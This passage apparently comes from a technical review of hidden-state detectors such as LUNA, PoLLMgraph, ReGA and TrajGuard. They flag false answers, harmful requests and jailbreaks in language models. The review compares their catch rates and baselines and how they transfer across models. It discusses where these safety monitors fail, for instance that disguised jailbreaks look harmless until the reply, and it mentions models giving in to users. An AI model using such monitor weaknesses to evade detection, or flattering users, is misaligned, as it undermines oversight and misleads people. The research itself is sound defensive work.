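At the more favourable threshold, ReGA catches an average of 51% of jailbreaks for Llama 2, 49% for Vicuna, 46% for Qwen, 40% for Mistral, 18% for Baichuan and 7% for Koala. Wei and colleagues write that it catches nearly 50% for most models, but that figure fits only three of the six.

On Vicuna, ReGA catches 18% of WildJailbreak prompts at the maximal-accuracy threshold and 5% at the other. The disguised request in ReGA's worked cases comes from WildJailbreak, and ReGA rejected it on Vicuna at both thresholds, which is not typical.

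The low rates have two plausible explanations. ReGA may have learned the phrasing of AdvBench, and would then miss harmful requests worded differently. Wang and colleagues found the opposite error in probes, which flagged harmless requests because they were phrased like those in AdvBench. Alternatively, the language model's hidden states may not distinguish a disguised request from a harmless one, in which case no detector that reads them could do well.

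Adding some jailbreaks to the reference data and testing on others would help decide between these explanations. If the catch rate rose sharply, the information must already have been in the hidden states. The test would also need harmless prompts with similar disguises, since otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging every elaborate prompt. Wei and colleagues did not run this experiment. They report catch rates at only two fixed thresholds, so it is also possible that ReGA ranks jailbreaks below most harmless prompts and needs a stricter threshold.

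Another test used four kinds of unsafe request from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. ReGA caught 76% of requests on potentially inappropriate topics, 72% of those for hate speech, 47% of those for help with crimes or torts, and 36% of those for advice that the model may not be qualified to give. Wei and colleagues suggest that ReGA does best on harms close to those in its reference data. But then it should do well on crime, because AdvBench includes requests for help with crimes, such as the script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The wording of the SORRY-Bench requests may matter more than their subject. The low figure for advice is less worrying, because a request for advice need not be malicious and people may disagree about whether the model should refuse it.

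### One abstraction for several failures

Song and colleagues call LUNA a universal framework, but only its procedure is universal. Even the best settings vary from task to task.

| Task | Model | Best setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Llama2 | Gaussian mixture, 2,048 components, 200 states | 0.85 |
| Adversarial changes | Llama2 | Grid, 5 components, 15 intervals each | 0.80 |
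| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | K-means, 1,024 components, 400 states | 0.69 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | K-means, 2,048 components, 600 states | 0.90 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama | Grid, 5 components, 10 intervals each | 0.73 |

The same model writes short programs for both HumanEval and MBPP, but the best setting is 600 clusters for one and a grid of 100,000 cells for the other. The choice matters little on MBPP, where the five best settings are within 0.01 of each other. A few settings work well on more than one task. For example, the grid with 15 intervals in each of five dimensions is among the five best on Llama2 for both unusual style (0.83) and adversarial changes.

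Keeping the states and replacing only their scores would take less work. A builder could fit the partition once on ordinary text, then attach one set of scores for false answers and another for harmful requests. The general-purpose chain that Wei and colleagues compared with ReGA works much like this. Its average on HarmBench was poor, but its results differed widely between models. It caught at most 1% of the harmful requests on Llama 2, Koala and Baichuan. On Vicuna it caught 57% but also flagged 46% of ordinary requests. But LUNA's own results vary so much with the settings that tests of one version cannot rule out the idea.

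### Why a new language model breaks the abstraction

Zhu and colleagues present their test on T5-11B as evidence that PoLLMgraph generalises across architectures. T5 has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer, while the Llama models have only a decoder. The HMMs scored 0.73 and 0.76 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 and 0.74 on HaluEval, ahead of the probes. But the method was refitted to T5, with states and probabilities computed from T5's own hidden states, and states fitted to a Llama model would have been useless there.

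One obstacle to reusing an abstraction on a new model is that hidden states can differ in size. A PCA direction fitted to Llama-7B has 4,096 numbers and a hidden state from Llama-13B has 5,120, so they have no dot product. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) says that detectors defined on the original hidden states do not transfer readily because models vary in width and number of layers.

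Equal widths would not be enough either, because training does not fix what each coordinate means. Suppose a layer outputs h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. If R is a rotation, replacing h with Rh and W with WR<sup>T</sup> changes nothing in the result:

(WR<sup>T</sup>)(Rh) = Wh.

Real transformers contain other operations that complicate the substitution, but there is still no reason to expect two models trained from different random initializations to use the same coordinates.

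Suppose an abstraction has two centres in two dimensions, (4, 0), typical of true answers, and (0, 4), typical of false ones. A second model works identically except that its hidden states are rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its true answers are at (0, 4) and its false ones at (−4, 0). Both points are closer to the old centre for false answers, so the detector rejects every answer.

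Real models differ in more than a rotation. If they differed only by a rotation, rotating the centres too would restore the old states exactly, because rotation preserves distances. Refitting the PCA on unlabelled text would also recover the old coordinates, except that some might have the opposite sign.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another, using five pairs of recent models. They mapped the hidden states to vectors of equal length, trained a small neural network to detect false answers from one model and applied it to the other. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about chance. It rose to between 0.62 and 0.67 when they averaged the tokens' vectors using weights based on the distances between them.

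They also checked whether answers that are similar in one model are also similar in another. For each of 5,000 answers, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model. With raw hidden states, the two lists shared 3% to 11% of their members, compared with 0.2% for random lists. Using distances between tokens raised the overlap to between 17% and 30%. Different models therefore represent answers in partly similar ways, but not similarly enough for a partition to carry over unchanged from one model to another.

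Transferring a Markov detector between models is also difficult because models often divide text into different tokens. If a word is one token in the first model and three in the second, the second may stay in the same abstract state for two extra steps. The first model's transition table would then be wrong for the second, even if their states matched perfectly.

### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

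Fine-tuning usually preserves the hidden-state width and the tokens, and the new model starts from the old one's coordinates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether this is enough for probes that detect harmful requests to keep working. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it, unchanged, to a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and to the developer's chat version.

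The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed little. The changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, which is still 0.82 at 35 degrees.

A partition may be more fragile than a linear probe, because a probe's score changes only when a vector moves along one direction, while a cluster assignment can change when the vector moves in any direction the abstraction keeps. Suppose a probe reads only the first coordinate and an abstraction has centres at (0, 0) and (0, 4). If fine-tuning adds 3 to the second coordinate of every vector, the probe's scores stay the same, but a vector that was at (0, 0) moves to (0, 3) and is now assigned to the centre at (0,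 4). Shifts in more directions can change the assignments when an abstraction keeps eight directions, and in many more when it keeps 1,024.

The transitions may change as well, as Harrasse and colleagues found when they compared base models with their reasoning versions. They also checked whether one step of memory is enough. If it is, squaring the transition table T should give the observed probabilities of moving from one regime to another in two steps:

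P(s<sub>t+2</sub> = j | s<sub>t</sub> = i) ≈ (T<sup>2</sup>)<sub>ij</sub>.

Markov chains fit reasoning models more closely than base models, so fine-tuning can affect both a chain's probabilities and how well it fits. Because every model was refitted, these results do not show how much worse an old transition table would perform.

Zhu and colleagues note that PoLLMgraph has not been tested on models that undergo extra fine-tuning. They already had suitable models for this test, since Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B are fine-tuned versions of Llama-13B. Fitting the detector on Llama-13B and scoring the other two models' traces would show whether it still works after fine-tuning.

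### A regime-switching model on another language model

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the four-regime model to one language model's reasoning on one set of questions, then measured how well it predicted the next hidden state when the language model or the questions were different. The table gives the range of R² over four such fits.

| Tested on | R² |
|---|---|
| Same model, same questions | 0.69–0.74 |
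| Same model, other questions | 0.60–0.66 |
| Smaller model from the same family, same questions | 0.55 |
| Model from another family | 0.28–0.48 |

A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, for example, scores 0.73 on that combination, 0.65 on Llama-2-70B's StrategyQA reasoning and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's GSM8K reasoning. The loss from changing questions may be smaller than it looks, because the first row appears to measure performance on the fitting data. Carson and Reisizadeh say they used all available traces for both fitting and evaluation.

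The scores across families are harder to interpret. It is again unclear how one set of PCA directions can fit models of different widths. An R² above zero also does not prove that the regimes transferred. The formula adds a movement to the current hidden state, so it predicts fairly well whenever consecutive hidden states are similar. In the main experiment, regimes with constant pushes alone reached an R² of 0.35, about the middle of the range for other families. Carson and Reisizadeh say that the transferred model often beats a single linear law in these cases, but they do not show the comparison.

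### Aligning the hidden states of two models

Instead of refitting the detector, a builder could translate the new model's hidden states into the old model's coordinates. Alpman and Altun do this for probes with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. They run the same 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and subtract each model's mean. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the resulting vectors for sentence i, the method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

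Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖b<sub>i</sub> − Ra<sub>i</sub>‖².

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> = UDV<sup>T</sup>, which gives R = UV<sup>T</sup>. A variant handles models of different widths.

The tests covered 30 pairings of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. A simple probe that separates true from false statements in TruthfulQA reached an AUROC of 0.82 when transferred to another model, compared with 0.87 for the same type of probe trained on that model. Transfer was worse when the label depended on the model's behaviour. For a probe that predicts whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models gave in to the user on different prompts.

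More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes worse, because they stretched some directions and shrank others. The same distortion would probably harm a K-means partition, which depends on distances.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also transferred probes from a Qwen model to Mistral-7B without new labels, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.97 on five concepts, including toxicity and jailbreaking. For a larger Qwen model, increasing the alignment data from about 5,000 to 76,000 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873. Models also differ in depth, so a builder has to decide which layers of one model to match with which layers of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns these matches from data and uses a hallucination probe as one of its tests.

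No one appears to have tried such an alignment with LUNA, PoLLMgraph or ReGA. ReGA would be the easiest to move to another model because it keeps only eight directions. A map fitted to 600 centred vectors covers at most 599 dimensions, too few for PoLLMgraph's 1,024. Alpman and Altun aligned only the last token of each prompt, but the vectors here would have to come from tokens throughout the text. The mismatch between tokens would still remain, though recording one hidden state per sentence, as the regime-switching models do, would avoid it.

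Another option is to have one fixed model read every other model's output, so that the detector doesn't have to be rebuilt for each model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to find where false passages begin in text from Mistral-7B. The area under its precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more of the starting points with fewer false alarms, was 0.242. The best result from Mistral's own hidden states was 0.221. The test had only 57 starting points and one run, so the difference could easily be chance, but Qwen at least came close to matching Mistral's own hidden states.

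## Do Markov detectors beat simpler ones?

PoLLMgraph and ReGA both beat most of the simpler methods tested in their own papers. But other researchers have got much higher scores from similar simple methods, so a Markov detector's lead depends a good deal on how well the simpler methods are implemented.

### Three kinds of rival

The cheapest rivals use the probabilities that a language model computes for its next token anyway. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the entropy is high:

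H<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>w</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(w) log p<sub>t</sub>(w),

where p<sub>t</sub>(w) is the probability of token w at step t. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. The average over an answer's tokens serves as a suspicion score. A close relative is the average log-probability of the tokens the model picked. These scores need no labelled examples, except to set a threshold. Their weakness is that a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of a true answer, or put nearly all of it on a popular misconception.

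Probes use labelled hidden states. A linear probe estimates the probability that an answer is false as

P(false | h) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe can use any direction that separates true from false answers, even one with little variance. LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA compress and cluster the hidden states before they use the labels, so they may lose such a direction. On the other hand, probes easily overfit when labels are scarce.

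The third group follows the path of the hidden states without dividing the space into abstract states. These detectors measure, for example, how far the vectors travel or whether they drift towards a region typical of harmful text. They need no transition table and have no cluster boundaries that a vector could cross by accident. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion* (2026) argues that the last token's vector, or the mean over all tokens, leaves out patterns in the sequence. This is the main argument for these methods, and Markov detectors rest on it too, so these methods are their closest competitors.

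### The online safety benchmark

*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of simple detectors. It tested eight methods that can run while a model is still writing, using eight language models and seven datasets of questions, toxic text, translation and code. None of the methods is a Markov model, although some of the team also worked on LUNA.

Two of the methods read the model's internal values. The clustering monitor runs K-means on data from safe outputs and raises an alarm when a new vector is too far from the nearest centre. It resembles a Markov detector with the state scores and transitions removed. The box monitor records the range of values that neurons in the late layers normally take, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it. These are the results for Vicuna-7B on TruthfulQA:

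| Method | AUROC | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Average likelihood | 0.79 | 0.00001 |
| Clustering monitor | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several answers) | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| Box monitor | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The clustering monitor detects false answers about as well as average entropy but takes roughly 70,000 times as long. This slowness is probably due to the implementation, since ReGA also assigns K-means states and takes only 0.01 seconds. The box monitor misses few false answers, but only because it flags so many answers. On Alpaca its AUROC is 0.30, which means it usually ranks true answers as more suspicious than false ones.

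Using hidden states helps more with detecting toxic text. The clustering monitor has the highest AUROC for toxicity on Llama (0.75) and Llama 2 (0.77), while average entropy scores 0.67 and 0.63. A model can assign high probability to the words of an insult, so its next-token probabilities are a weak sign of toxicity.

Some of the benchmark's numbers cannot be right, however, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence that one method is better. One of the eight methods raises alarms at random and should score 0.50, but it scores 0.56 to 0.58 on the 2,400 toxicity prompts for all four models. Its score for Vicuna on TruthfulQA is 0.52 in one table and 0.72 in another. Xie and colleagues also tried picking one of five detectors at random for each answer, which should score near the average of the five but scored 0.81, higher than any of them.

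In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues asked how early a reader can recognise a bad output. They cut off 50 randomly chosen bad outputs at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their length, and had three people and an automatic judge assess the fragments.

| Bad outputs | Recognised from the first quarter, by people | By the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | 88% | 64% |
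| Toxic continuations | 71% | 78% |
| Programs that fail their tests (MBPP) | 8% | not tested |

For example, Llama began an answer by writing that the Sun's position at birth has a major impact on personality. With programs, by contrast, people recognised only 15% of the faulty ones even when they had three-quarters of the code.

An alarm during the first quarter of an answer could save the user from reading the rest and the operator from paying to generate it. But the pilot included only bad outputs, so a reader who flagged every fragment would have scored 100%. It also tested human readers of the text rather than a detector that uses hidden states. To test whether a Markov detector can recognize bad outputs that early, one could score traces cut off after a quarter of their tokens.

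### The same baseline scores differently in different papers

Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 for their uncertainty baseline on TruthfulQA, hardly better than chance. In the benchmark, average entropy has a mean AUROC of 0.76 on the same questions. Both teams used a version of GPT-3 trained to judge truthfulness and included Alpaca and Vicuna, though in different sizes.

A third team found that token probabilities were poor detectors. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) tested perplexity on four question sets. Perplexity is high when the model gives its chosen tokens low probabilities.

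| Baseline | Tested by | Language models | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Zhu and colleagues | Four with 13 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | 0.52–0.54 |
| Average entropy | Xie and colleagues | Four with 7 billion | TruthfulQA | 0.76 (mean) |
| Repeated answers | Zhu and colleagues | Four with 13 billion | TruthfulQA | 0.60–0.65 |
| Repeated answers | Xie and colleagues | Four with 7 billion | TruthfulQA | 0.58–0.86 |
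| Perplexity | Chatterjee and colleagues | Three Llama models, 3 to 8 billion | Average of four sets | 0.46–0.57 |

Model size can hardly explain a gap of more than 0.2 between two versions of Vicuna. The prompt, the length of the answers and the exact formula may all matter. A sum of log-probabilities, unlike an average, falls with every extra token, so it partly measures length. *U-Space* (2026) describes recent work that checks for this by recalculating the scores within groups of answers with similar word counts. PoLLMgraph would benefit from the same check, because it also multiplies one factor per token.

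How well PoLLMgraph's detectors compare with simpler ones depends on the baseline. Its hidden Markov models beat the weaker uncertainty baseline (0.54) by about 0.3, but beat the stronger baseline (0.76) by only about 0.1. Its plain Markov chains look useful against the weaker baseline but score below the stronger one.

LUNA and the benchmark both tested two of the same language models on TruthfulQA, so their results can be roughly compared. On Llama2-7B, all four methods based on output probabilities scored at least 0.73, while LUNA's best setting reached 0.69. On Alpaca-7B, the output-probability methods scored about 0.6 or less, while LUNA's settings averaged 0.67. On code, average entropy scored 0.78 on HumanEval and 0.50 on MBPP, while LUNA averaged 0.69 and 0.67 with a larger version of CodeLlama. Neither approach scored higher in every comparison, but LUNA's results varied less between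 tasks.

Probe scores vary just as much between papers. On HaluEval, the best probe in PoLLMgraph's comparison scored 0.62 to 0.65. In *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on last-layer hidden states classified 76% of HaluEval answers correctly for both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84 if the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. PoLLMgraph's HMMs scored 0.71 to 0.75 on HaluEval, though with different language models and possibly different answers.

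That classifier's accuracy fell to 52% on news summaries and 50% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so it had learned something specific to HaluEval. PoLLMgraph also lost accuracy on a new dataset but stayed above chance.

The same experiments support one idea behind PoLLMgraph, that looking at several tokens helps detection, but they also show that this doesn't require a Markov chain. With all their features combined, Wang and colleagues' HaluProbe system reached 87% accuracy on Llama-2-7B when it classified overlapping windows of four tokens, compared with 74% for single tokens and 51% for the last token alone.

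### What hidden states add to the output

Even a good hidden-state detector may add nothing to what can be learned from the output. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses everything else. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a number that does not exist. The other task is multiple choice.

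The output-side detector combines five kinds of information: the answer, its form (such as its length), its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. A separate logistic regression scores each kind, and a final one combines the scores. The researchers then added a score from a probe on the hidden states and measured the change on held-out examples.

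| Task | Model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states score above 0.9 by themselves on the open-ended task but add almost nothing. For Qwen, presenting the catalogue numbers to the probe differently raised the gain to 0.004.

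The gains are more alike when measured as a share of the remaining errors. An AUROC of 0.971 means that the detector ranks 2.9% of pairs wrongly, and hidden states reduce this to 2.5%. In all four rows, they remove between 14% and 17% of the wrongly ranked pairs. The gain on the open-ended task is therefore small mostly because there were few errors left to remove.

That task is also unusual because most false answers are harder to recognise from a short string. A detector given only the catalogue number reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, but it may have memorised which numbers are invented, since the same numbers could appear in the training and test data. The multiple-choice result is probably a better guide to ordinary questions, and there the hidden states alone slightly beat the whole output-side detector.

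A high AUROC alone does not show that a hidden-state detector, such as LUNA, PoLLMgraph or ReGA, is worth adding. Its builder would need to report the score of a strong output-side detector with and without it. The gain depends on how good the output-side detector is. When Li and colleagues included Llama's full response in the multiple-choice baseline, instead of only the option it chose, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

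The experiment leaves open whether a Markov model would add more. Li and colleagues gave the probe one vector per answer, either the average over the tokens of the catalogue numbers or the vector at the answer letter. A Markov model could detect a pattern across many tokens that this vector misses. But a more flexible model can also do worse. On the multiple-choice questions, replacing Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is within the range of chance. With only 1,750 labelled questions, a Markov model with thousands of transition probabilities could have the same problem.

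### Recent detectors that follow the path

*CLUE*, a method for checking step-by-step reasoning, reduces the whole path to its two ends. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end:

Δ = h<sub>end</sub> − h<sub>start</sub>.

They do this at every layer and average Δ separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 incorrect ones. They classify a new solution as correct if its Δ is closer to the average for correct solutions. The tests used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last column below gives the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict, calculated from how often each model was right.

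| Language model | Problems | CLUE | Always the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 81% | 55% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 85% | 65% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 81% | 79% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 78% | 75% |

CLUE is impressive on the weaker model. On the stronger one, Polaris, it adds little to the raw accuracy, although it identifies between 50% and 70% of the wrong solutions. Its accuracy was about 60% on questions from law, physics, finance and other fields.

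Liang and colleagues also used the distances to choose among 64 attempts at each problem. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, a vote among the 16 best-ranked attempts solved 21 of the 30 problems (70%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64. The method did not help much with two models trained only to imitate good solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which also penalises wrong answers, makes correct and incorrect reasoning easier to tell apart in the hidden states.

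CLUE uses only the start and end of the path, so its success on Nemotron shows that a detector can work well without any transitions. The middle of the path might still be useful, since nobody has tested whether adding it improves detection.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (March 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state at each layer and its hidden state at the last layer. They then find the layer τ where this similarity curve bends most sharply. One score measures how steady the curve is before τ, and the other measures its average slope afterwards. The answer's score is a weighted sum over its tokens.

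Bu and colleagues tested the method on four question sets and six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 and was higher in every case than that of the baselines, which included the entropy of the output (0.58 to 0.74) and methods that compare several answers. The method needs no labels for training and only one pass through the model. Bu and colleagues did not compare it with a probe, the obvious alternative among methods that use hidden states.

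Their second score uses less of the path than it seems to. If s<sub>l</sub> is the similarity at layer l and L is the last layer, the steps after the bend cancel:

(1/(L − τ)) Σ<sub>l=τ+1</sub><sup>L</sup> (s<sub>l</sub> − s<sub>l−1</sub>) = (1 − s<sub>τ</sub>) / (L − τ),

because the last layer's similarity to itself is 1. Only the position and height of the bend matter. The two scores are also weak individually. For Qwen-7B on one set of questions they score 0.51 and 0.47, yet their sum scores 0.77. This can happen if adding them cancels a source of noise that affects both, but it is surprising enough to deserve a rerun.

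*TrajGuard* is a defence against jailbreaks that watches the reply as the model writes it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, fitted one bell-shaped cloud to the hidden states of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 harmful ones. At each token, the risk score is

r<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>harmless</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) − d<sub>harmful</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>),

where each d is the distance to the centre of a cloud, adjusted for its shape. The score rises as the reply moves away from harmless text and towards harmful text. TrajGuard smooths it over layers and recent tokens. If it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks the language model itself whether the text is safe.

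Liu and colleagues found that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts often start close to those of harmless prompts and drift towards those of harmful ones only during the reply. On Llama-2-7B, the drift took more than 37 tokens. If this holds generally, it may help explain why ReGA catches so few jailbreaks, since a disguised request might look harmless until the model begins to answer it.

Across twelve kinds of jailbreak and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TrajGuard cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 5%. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that reads only the prompt, cut it to 8%. TrajGuard's larger advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. On harmless prompts with alarming words, it wrongly blocked 1.5% more than the undefended model, compared with 12.4% more for Qwen3Guard. It added only 5.2 milliseconds per token.

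Much of this precision comes from the second check. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the false-alarm rate rose to 18.4%. The path of the hidden states is therefore a good way to decide when to run the second check, but a poor basis for blocking a reply on its own. A Markov detector might make that decision equally well. A fair test would replace r<sub>t</sub> with ReGA's score and keep the rest of the system.

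### What an AUROC means in use

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, and 5% of all answers are false. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are false and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 true answers. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, about 17%, are correct.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.88, PoLLMgraph's best score on TruthfulQA, would perform roughly like this. The table shows other cases, again with 5% false answers and assuming that the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width.

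| AUROC | Caught at 20% false alarms | Correct alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46% | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.76 | 56% | 13% | 9% | 33% |
| 0.88 | 79% | 17% | 25% | 57% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 20% | 72% | 79% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, even a detector that caught every false answer would be right in only 21% of its alarms. A stricter threshold raises that share, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 then misses three-quarters of the false answers. Comparing detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1% would therefore be more useful than comparing AUROCs, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot at that rate.

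A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a second check. In the example, a slower but better judge would read only 230 of the 1,000 answers, including 40 of the 50 false ones. TrajGuard works this way. On everyday instructions, it runs its second check about 6 times per 100 requests.

### Few labels

The strongest argument for a Markov detector is that it can learn from few labelled answers. With 82, PoLLMgraph's HMM scored 0.85 and the best probe scored 0.67. ReGA used 640 labelled texts, whereas CLUE used 20,000 labelled solutions and TrajGuard used 18,000 labelled instructions.

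Those large numbers are not minimums, however. CLUE only needs two averages, and averaging over a few hundred solutions might work nearly as well. Its labels also did not require human annotators, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem.

Scores that need no labels, such as average entropy and Chatterjee and colleagues' HIDE, are a more serious challenge. HIDE measures how strongly the hidden states of the answer depend on those of the question. It averaged 0.69 to 0.73 on the three Llama models where perplexity was close to chance. If such a score reaches 0.76 on a user's questions, labeling 82 answers would add perhaps 0.1, and the user would have to label more answers to confirm that gain.

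Comparing the Markov model with a probe trained on every token instead of one per answer, using the same compression to 1,024 components, would show whether the Markov model itself makes better use of scarce labels.

### Scores for every token

Markov detectors assign a state to every token, so in principle they can locate where an answer goes wrong. The evidence that they do this accurately is weak. In PoLLMgraph's printed examples, the highest scores often fall on words that are not part of the error.

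Other methods also produce a score for every token. Entropy does so with almost no computation, Bu and colleagues calculate token scores before combining them, and TrajGuard acts on its token scores, usually within 18 to 33 tokens of the start of a reply. To show an advantage here, a Markov detector would have to find the false words that people have marked in texts better than entropy does.

### Readable states

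An abstract state is easier to inspect than a vector of 4,096 numbers because an analyst can list the tokens assigned to it and see which state came next in each trace.

An analyst can learn from a state's score which texts visited the state, but not why they did. A low score in ReGA may reflect the phrasing of AdvBench rather than harm, and LUNA's state 159 may indicate difficult questions rather than errors.

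The best evidence that people can interpret a Markov model's states comes from the regime-switching model of Harrasse and colleagues, in which one regime contained most of the sentences that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. That model has only a handful of regimes, though, and PoLLMgraph's 250 abstract states would be harder to interpret.

States may not be stable either, because K-means can divide the same data differently each time it runs. An analyst who has worked out what state 12 means may find no equivalent state after the next run.

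A simple experiment could test whether people can interpret the states. One group would read twenty passages from a state and write a short description of it. A second group would use that description to pick out new passages from the same state, mixed with passages from other states. If the second group did no better than chance, the states would not be interpretable in any useful sense.
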